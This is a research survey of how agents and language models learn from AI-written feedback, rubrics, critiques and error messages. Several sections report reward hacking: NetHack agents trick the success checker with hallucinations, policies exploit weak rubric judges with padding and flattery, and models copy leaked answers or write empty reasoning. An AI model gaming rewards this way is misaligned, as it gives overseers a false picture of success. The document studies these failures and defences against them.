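Reasoning before the choice caused a problem here too. After writing an explanation, the model was almost certain of its answer, and training on labels near 0 or 1 made the chatbot's replies more extreme. Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%. In Bradley-Terry terms, even the clearest case then corresponded to a score difference of only $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. The training therefore didn't use the written explanation, and the limits removed most of the model's confidence from the labels.

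Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. This doesn't clearly show that AI labels are better, because the workers in this test were told to prefer replies that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels probably rewarded evasiveness. Too much training also led the chatbot to add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to provocative prompts.

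The previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, but the version Anthropic published in January 2026 includes the reasons for its guidance. Claude uses it to rank possible responses, as in the second stage above, and to write conversations and documents for training. In later experiments by Anthropic, training on model-written documents about the constitution improved alignment, and the improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. A model can therefore be trained on reasons written as ordinary text even when the reward is only a number.

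### Motif: a model ranks the game's own messages

NetHack, a dungeon game, prints short messages such as "The door opens." or "You hit the newt." on 10–20% of its screens. These messages work much like templates, but they describe what happened but not whether it was good. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used Llama 2 to make that judgement.

They collected messages from recorded games and asked Llama 2 which of two it preferred, or whether it had no preference. A reward model learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Where Llama 2 had no preference, training pushed the two scores together. (*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), which has a model compare stretches of traffic control, drops such pairs instead.) During play, the agent receives

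$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r(m) \ge \epsilon]\;\frac{r(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

for a message $m$, where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which are mostly noise, and dividing by the count stops the agent from opening and closing the same door forever.

Xi and colleagues used coded checks to determine whether an action was good and GPT-4 to word the feedback. In *Motif*, the language model instead evaluates text that the game supplies. The model never sees the screen or chooses a move, so it doesn't need to understand the game's controls.

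Agents trained only on this reward achieved higher game scores, lived longer and killed more monsters than agents trained on the score itself. This is probably because Llama 2 favoured events that tend to lead to progress, such as a door opening, so the reward came well before any gain in points. Changing one sentence in the prompt changed how the agents played. Adding an instruction to prefer agents that fight raised kills by 150%.

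In one task, the agent must find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on the game's reward combined with Llama 2's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, while no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations. But these agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, and then to stand peacefully near a monster until it looked like the Oracle, which the program that checked for success counted as finding the real one.

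Llama 2's feedback had not called for this trick, and agents trained on the game's reward alone never found it. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that the language model's reward produced an agent skilled enough to exploit a flaw in the game's reward. When they reworded the prompt with little change in meaning, the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle properly. The judge, rather than the policy, was now sensitive to wording, so one phrase affected all of training.

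### Rubrics: a checklist that becomes a number

Much recent work gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version, a judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

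with weights $w_j$ of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

A rubric is the closest thing in RLAIF to a set of templates. A person or model writes the criteria in advance, and an output either meets each one or doesn't. The list of failed criteria would be useful feedback, but combining the results into a single score discards it. For example, if a rubric has an essential criterion weighted 1.0 and two others weighted 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that meets only the essential criterion scores $1.0/2.0 = 0.5$. An answer that meets only the other two also scores $(0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.5$, so the policy gets the same reward for opposite faults.

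Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with rubrics that doctors wrote:

| Reward in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
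| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones if the model had a good answer to work from. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than comparing outputs with a reference answer. Privileged information helped here, as it did for the critics in MINT and customer service. In a related test, a fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt did poorly.

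Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. That can't explain all of the gain, because rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics help even where a program can check the final answer, since they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

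### When the policy learns the judge's weaknesses

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the output, $B$ is bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The biases include a liking for long answers, for flattery and for answers that vouch for their own correctness. Training raises $J$, and it makes no difference to the algorithm which term goes up. If padding an answer is easier than improving it, the policy will learn to pad.

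Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured false credit from AI judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the judge newly credited the model with satisfying. They counted a credit as false if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

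| Judge in training | False share of new credits, medicine | False share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise may occur because, as the policy runs out of criteria it can really satisfy, false credits make up more of what remains, even if it exploits the judge no more than before. But the answers did get worse on HealthBench, where the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training reward kept climbing. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

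The false credits were of three types, in similar numbers. The judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer never stated, or credited an answer that only matched the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, and the new answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A missing criterion is like a missing template in BabyAI, except that the BabyAI agent simply gets no feedback, whereas this policy was rewarded for answers with faults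 the rubric didn't list.

There are several replies to this besides a stronger judge:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy can't rely on exploiting the same criteria. Removing 30–50% worked best.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates the exploitation before training begins and repairs the rubric to catch the faults it exposes.
- Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it finds those answers without the rubric. When this difference stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped improving. In all four of their main runs, the signal came within 100 steps of the best point according to the reference judges.

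Human evaluation also helps show whether training improved the policy. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, with the rest ties. A majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% and the original in 13.3%. The annotators were not experts and the test was small, but people evidently saw the improvement too.

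Agents that read feedback are less exposed to this problem, at least in the experiments with Decision Transformers, which learn by imitating recorded actions. A false "well done" may teach the agent something wrong, but training gives it no incentive to seek more false praise. Converting the comments into a reward removes that protection.

### Bias that comes with the judge

A judge can also pass on its faults when the policy isn't exploiting them. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy may amplify the biases in its labels, and recommend trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Reversing the order of the outputs deals with position bias, but a preference for familiar text is harder to remove. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges recognise and favour their own writing, and that small local judges can give highly repeatable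 scores that barely correlate with people's. Choosing a judge from a different model family may help, but two families trained on similar text may share the same preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, accepts that AI labels can match human ones for summaries and dialogue, but warns that bias, overconfidence and unfamiliar inputs can cause a judge to distort the training goal.

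### The human work that remains

No person labels each example in these systems, but people still decide what the labels should mean:

| System | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| McCallum and colleagues' BabyAI feedback | 22 rules and templates, and the division of tasks into sub-goals |
| Xi and colleagues' feedback | Templates, expert policies and the prompts for GPT-4 |
| *Constitutional AI* | Principles, worked examples, 42,496 provocative prompts and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness |
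| *Motif* | The game's messages, the prompt and the reward threshold |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Instructions for writing rubrics, the weights and some of the reference answers |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates two kinds of judgement in *Constitutional AI*. Choosing the principles extends the designers' own views, while deciding whether a reply is "harmful" draws on how people use the word in the model's training text. Some models used as judges have learned from human labels more directly. Llama 2, for example, was trained on human preferences before it ranked NetHack messages.

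People also have to check the results. Lee and colleagues based their finding that AI labels can match human ones on about 18,000 ratings they collected from human evaluators.

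## Does a language-model learner need more than fixed messages?

RLAIF discards the judge's explanation and trains only on the score. A learner that is itself a language model could read the explanation. Differences in wording are also much less of a problem for it than for a small robot policy, because it can already interpret "grab" as "pick up". For this kind of learner, the main question is whether a message contains anything useful beyond the score.

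In the early experiments, people wrote the feedback. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, they commented on about 5,000 model-written summaries. The method, imitation learning from language feedback, trains the model on its best revisions. This worked better than training on human-written summaries. Choosing the best of 64 summaries with a reward model worked better still, and combining the two methods worked best. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could use the comments.

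In a companion experiment on code, people wrote more informative comments than InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that sometimes wrote "Great job!" about a broken program. InstructGPT's revisions were often correct anyway, so a good revision doesn't prove that the comment it was based on was good.

Training on the revision alone discards the comment. Tayal and colleagues describe later methods, such as ALT (2024), that keep the comment in the training context so that the model learns how comments lead to corrections.

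### Training the first attempt with critiques

Song and colleagues replaced the human commentators with a model and the imitation with reinforcement learning. They call this reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). The learner is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge is a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The learner answers a prompt $x_0$ with $y_0$, the judge writes a critique $c_0$ of up to 200 words, and the learner writes a revision $y_1$. The goal is to improve $y_0$, because users want a good answer the first time and won't supply a critique.

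RLTF does this in two ways. One is self-distillation, which trains the learner to give a good revision as its *first* answer. It compares each revision's reward with the average for first attempts, because comparing revisions only with each other would often teach the learner nothing. The learner writes eight attempts per prompt, and if critiques made 95% of revisions correct, all eight revisions would be correct about two-thirds of the time ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), leaving no difference in reward to learn from.

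The learner saw the critique when it wrote $y_1$ but trains on $y_1$ without it. The standard correction for this mismatch multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under these two conditions. On a set of competition problems, the logarithm of that ratio averaged 142 over a whole answer, which makes the correction unusable. Song and colleagues dropped it and accepted some bias to keep training stable.

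The other method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the judge's critique of its own attempt. It adds a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. (The full version sums the penalty over every attempt in the exchange.) It may seem odd that predicting criticism would improve answers. But if the learner solves one problem in a hundred, reward has almost nothing to say about the other 99 attempts, whereas each of them comes with a critique full of words to predict. The learner can also critique itself when in use, though the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

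These scores are for first attempts, with no critique available. The puzzle and maths scores are the proportion correct, and a model graded the stories from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward alone | Reward over both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
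| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO problems | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In Knights and Knaves, the learner works out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. The gains there and in Shortest Path are very large, but a program generated both the training and the test puzzles, so the two sets are very similar. The gains in maths are much smaller. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the best improvement over reward alone is about one problem.

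In Shortest Path, the learner finds a route through a grid with obstacles or answers "infeasible" if there isn't one. With reward alone, it got stuck answering "infeasible" to everything, so its score of 0.385 is presumably the proportion of grids with no route. Reward can't easily correct this habit, because a learner that never tries a route is never rewarded for finding one. A critique can point out the square it should have moved to.

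### One fixed sentence in place of the critique

Song and colleagues also tried replacing the critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was {correct/incorrect}" on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. They report the results only as curves. Under self-distillation, the fixed sentence did clearly worse than the critiques. When the learner trained on reward over both attempts, the choice of feedback made little difference to its first attempts at Knights and Knaves. They explain that neither kind of feedback has much influence on the first attempt without self-distillation.

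This is good evidence that a bare verdict isn't enough for self-distillation, but it isn't evidence against templates, because the fixed sentence changes the content of the feedback as well as the wording. Every critique already had to end with the same verdict, so the fixed sentence is roughly a critique with everything else removed. A fairer template would keep some of what was removed, such as "Your answer is incorrect. The first mistake is in step {number}." Nobody has tried this, but for Shortest Path a program could fill in the step number by following the learner's moves until one hits an obstacle.

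The judge also added much of its own knowledge. Its prompt contains no reference answer, but it is a far stronger model than the learner, and the prompt does not forbid it from solving the problem. In one Shortest Path example, the critique lists every square on a route from the start to the destination, and the learner turns the list into "right, down, down, down". In a maths example, the learner adds two numbers wrongly and the critique gives the correct sum, which is the answer. Some of RLTF's benefit may therefore come from the judge passing on solutions in its critiques.

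In the Knights and Knaves example, the critique correctly faults the learner for trusting one character because of that character's own claim, and suggests using truth tables and looking for contradictions. The revision identifies all five people correctly, but its reasoning only describes tests ("Let's directly test for contradictions") without carrying any out. Since the reward depends on the answer, self-distillation would also make this empty reasoning more likely.

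### Learning from error messages

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) does not use a larger judge. In its main experiment, the learner solves programming problems and gets feedback from running its code. One message reports a division by zero, the line and function where it happened, and the last input the program received. This message is a template with slots, and it gives the learner much more information than "incorrect" would.

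Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), doesn't ask for a revision. It puts the feedback $f$ in the prompt and has the same model reread its original answer, token by token. If a token now looks less likely, the model would probably have written something else had it known about the error. The advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a token $\hat{y}$ at position $t$, is

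$$A_t(\hat{y}) = \log \frac{\pi(\hat{y} \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y} \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

For example, Hübotter and colleagues ask a model for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the paper:

| Possible next token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
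|---|---|---|---|
| `range`, after `list(` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| `+`, after `n` | 0.95 | 0.10 | $\ln(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.25$ |
| `)`, after `n` | 0.04 | 0.88 | $\ln(0.88/0.04) \approx 3.09$ |

Training leaves `range` alone, discourages `+` and encourages the closing bracket, even though the model never wrote a bracket there. GRPO, the reward-only method that both papers use for comparison, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If two of eight attempts pass, every token in a failed attempt gets an advantage of $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, including `range`, which was correct. If all eight fail, every token gets an advantage of 0.

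On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Some of the benefit comes from scoring each token separately, and some comes from the feedback itself, since SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages into one number per answer.

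However, the model rereading an answer doesn't see only error messages. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the prompt includes that solution. Hübotter and colleagues compared the sources over the first 60 training steps:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error message | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

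Error messages alone led to results no better than GRPO eventually reached with reward alone, although GRPO trained for longer. The big gain also required the model's own solutions. Small changes to the prompt's form made little difference, which fits the idea that content affects a language model more than wording does.

The benefit of error messages was clearer on very hard problems, which the starting model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 tries. The model trained on one problem at a time until it found a solution, and reward alone would have given it nothing to learn from before then. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either sampling repeatedly from the original model or giving that model the earlier feedback in a long conversation.

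The main result doesn't seem to measure success on new problems, because training and validation appear to use the same 131 problems. A random half of the tests provides feedback during training, and the full set determines the score. GRPO had the same arrangement, so its comparison with SDPO is fair. The science and tool-use tasks did have separate test questions, and SDPO averaged 70.2% on them, against 66.6% for GRPO. However, SDPO had no error messages on those tasks and learned only from the model's successful attempts.

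The method also needs a model that can interpret the feedback. SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model, and worse with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. This resembles the old GPT-3 result, though the required model size has fallen greatly since 2023.

### When the message gives away the answer

A more informative message isn't always better for training. In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case by putting the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt during training. Training accuracy rose sharply, but test accuracy was no better than GRPO's.

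The model had learned to copy the answer, because any response that ends with the right answer earns reward and copying is easier than solving the problem. At test time, it has no answer to copy. Li and colleagues gave the model only the answer, without a critique, but a critique that contains the answer also lets the model earn reward by copying. This is a good reason for instructions like the one in MINT that forbids the critic to disclose the solution.

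Their remedy is to have the model go back to one of its earlier attempts, criticise it step by step and write a new solution without even being told whether the old one was right. Averaged over four maths tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 44.3%, compared with 42.8% under GRPO, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.0%, compared with 62.3%. When the models could also correct themselves during the test, they reached 45.8% and 67.8%.

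Li and colleagues also tried giving the model correct solutions to *other* problems, which can't leak the answer. It mostly solved the problem from scratch without using them. Summarising the solutions as general principles, and using only those from very similar problems, made them useful. Accuracy without any help at test time was then 44.7% for the smaller model and 64.9% for the larger. Using both kinds of feedback together was no better than using one.

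RLTF and SDPO are less likely to teach copying because the learner trains on an answer with the message removed from the prompt, so it can't learn to look for the answer there. It can still learn to state an answer without a proper derivation, as in the Knights and Knaves example.

### When is a sentence worth more than a score?

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) works out how much difference the content of feedback can make. In its model, an agent chooses an action and receives a comment but never sees its reward. The agent has a set of hypotheses about how the problem works, and after each comment it rules out those that don't fit.

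The *transfer eluder dimension* measures difficulty. As the agent tries one action after another, an action is informative if two hypotheses fit all the comments so far but disagree about that action's reward by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence in which every action is informative. (The formal definition allows for noise and for any threshold of at least $\epsilon$.) A low dimension means that comments quickly settle which actions are good.

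Their main example is a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $|\mathcal{S}|$ options for each, where reward is 1 only if every step is right. It works like a combination lock. The last column shows the order of magnitude for five steps with ten options each:

| Feedback | Difficulty | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $O(\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L)$ | 100,000 |
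| Which step is the first mistake | $O(\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L)$ | 50 |
| What the first mistake should have been | $O(L)$ | 5 |
| The full solution | $O(1)$ | 1 |

With only a verdict, the agent may have to try every combination. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can solve one step at a time, with at most ten tries each. This is by far the largest reduction in tries in the table, and the feedback only has to include a number between 1 and 5. A template with one slot could supply that number, so in this example a template can be exponentially better than reward. The fixed sentence in Song and colleagues' test corresponds to the top row.

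Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from comments is no harder, by this measure, than learning from reward if the comments can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. The comment "Incorrect" meets this condition, as does any critique that includes an accurate verdict. Random text does not, and it makes the dimension infinite.

The proof assumes that the agent can tell whether a hypothesis fits a comment, and that the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well, on average, as any other. It still holds if the critic makes occasional random errors, but not if the errors are consistent. A critic that regularly blames step 4 for a mistake in step 2 would lead the agent to rule out the true hypothesis. This matters in practice because the models tested on long attempts often failed to find the exact step that went wrong.

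*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) partly answers this question with a method that tests whatever it extracts from a comment before relying on it. In a film recommendation task, the method succeeded within 20 tries 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for ordinary prompting. It also handled errors in the extracted information better, as long as it could reliably detect contradictions.

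Both papers concern agents that learn within a conversation without changing their weights, so the theory can't predict the results of RLTF or SDPO. Xu and colleagues' algorithm beat step-by-step prompting on Battleship and Minesweeper, but those tests compared ways of exploring, not kinds of feedback. The dimension can also exaggerate the difficulty of learning. It is infinite when a comment names the best action but gives no information about rewards, even though the agent only has to take that action.

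### Comparisons from later in 2026

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closest to comparing a fixed sentence with a critique while holding the location of the mistake constant. It starts from on-policy distillation, in which a small student writes a solution and a larger teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. This method breaks down after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher tends to continue the student's faulty reasoning. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it succeeded 82% of the time when it started afresh but only 29% when it continued from late in a wrong solution. Yet about three-quarters of the errors the teacher flagged were real, according to another model that had the answer.

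The method, CriticOPD, makes use of this. The teacher sees the reference answer and lists the student's errors, each with a short fix. The student keeps its solution up to the last error and rewrites the rest with the critique in view. The teacher scores the new part with the critique in view too, and the student trains on it without the critique. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the average on six maths tests from 50.1 to 54.7. Varying what the student and teacher saw gave these averages:

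| Feedback during the rewrite | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6 |
| Critique only | 53.7 |
| Generic sentence | 53.1 |
| Correct answer only | 48.7 |
| No rewrite (ordinary distillation) | 50.1 |

The generic sentence kept about two-thirds of the gain. It came within 0.6 points of the critique without the answer, a gap barely larger than the noise between training runs, and each variant had only one run. Giving the student only the answer was worse than no rewrite, probably because the student reached that answer without correcting its derivation. Leaked answers can therefore do harm, at least when they come without an explanation.

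Fixed messages look much more effective here than in RLTF, but the student also had other help. The critic apparently still chose where the student restarted, so the generic sentence came just after a mistake. This gave the student something like the second row of Xu and colleagues' table, while the fixed sentence in RLTF came after a complete answer. The teacher also scored every token, which gave the student far more guidance than a single reward. It's plausible that the critic helped mostly by finding the mistake and that describing it added little, but showing this would require repeating the experiment with a randomly chosen restart point.

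On longer tasks, the description may matter more. Zeng and colleagues found that shopping and customer-service agents did better when trained on critiques alone than on corrected actions alone, in every pairing of agent and environment. The critiques can include what to do instead, so they aren't only explanations. But the result still suggests that agents learn something from the reason for a correction that they don't learn from the correction itself.

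Open-ended writing has no first wrong step to find. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used real chatbot requests, each with a rubric. A coach model reads the reply and the rubric, then writes general advice for similar tasks, such as supporting abstract claims with concrete details. A frozen copy of the learner reads this advice. The learner doesn't see it, but trains to match the copy's token probabilities.

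In one comparison, the coach instead had to choose from ten fixed directives, such as "Improve factual accuracy". This is a set of templates with a model in charge of the conditions. The learner had 1.7 billion parameters and the coach 4 billion. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, a separate test of following precise instructions:

| Training signal | Score on chatbot requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
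| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| One of ten fixed directives | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Numerical reward | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Rubric, with no comment on the reply | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The directives helped, but less than a plain score from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues attribute this to how much information the feedback can carry. A choice of one directive from ten carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, the same as the score, while 1,024 tokens of advice could carry 17,600. They acknowledge that this last figure is only an upper limit. But the full critique could also carry thousands of bits, and it barely beat the score. It did worse than the rubric, which isn't specific to the reply, though the paper gives no margins of error and differences this small may not be real.

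The full critique also worsened the learner's performance on IFEval. Ye and colleagues think a prompt full of evaluation makes the frozen copy write more like a critic, and the learner then imitates it. A critique written for judging may therefore need to be rewritten as advice before it makes good training material.

Other work tries to get more out of very simple messages. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses one model both to write answers and to revise them. According to *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, the reviser sees only the attempt and whether it was right. This is the same information that Song and colleagues' fixed sentence gives, so the model has to find the mistake itself. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines the ideas behind RLTF's feedback modelling and SDPO. The agent learns to predict how its environment will respond to an action,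 and a copy of the agent that has seen the response shows the original agent what it should have done. Each kind of training made the other work better.
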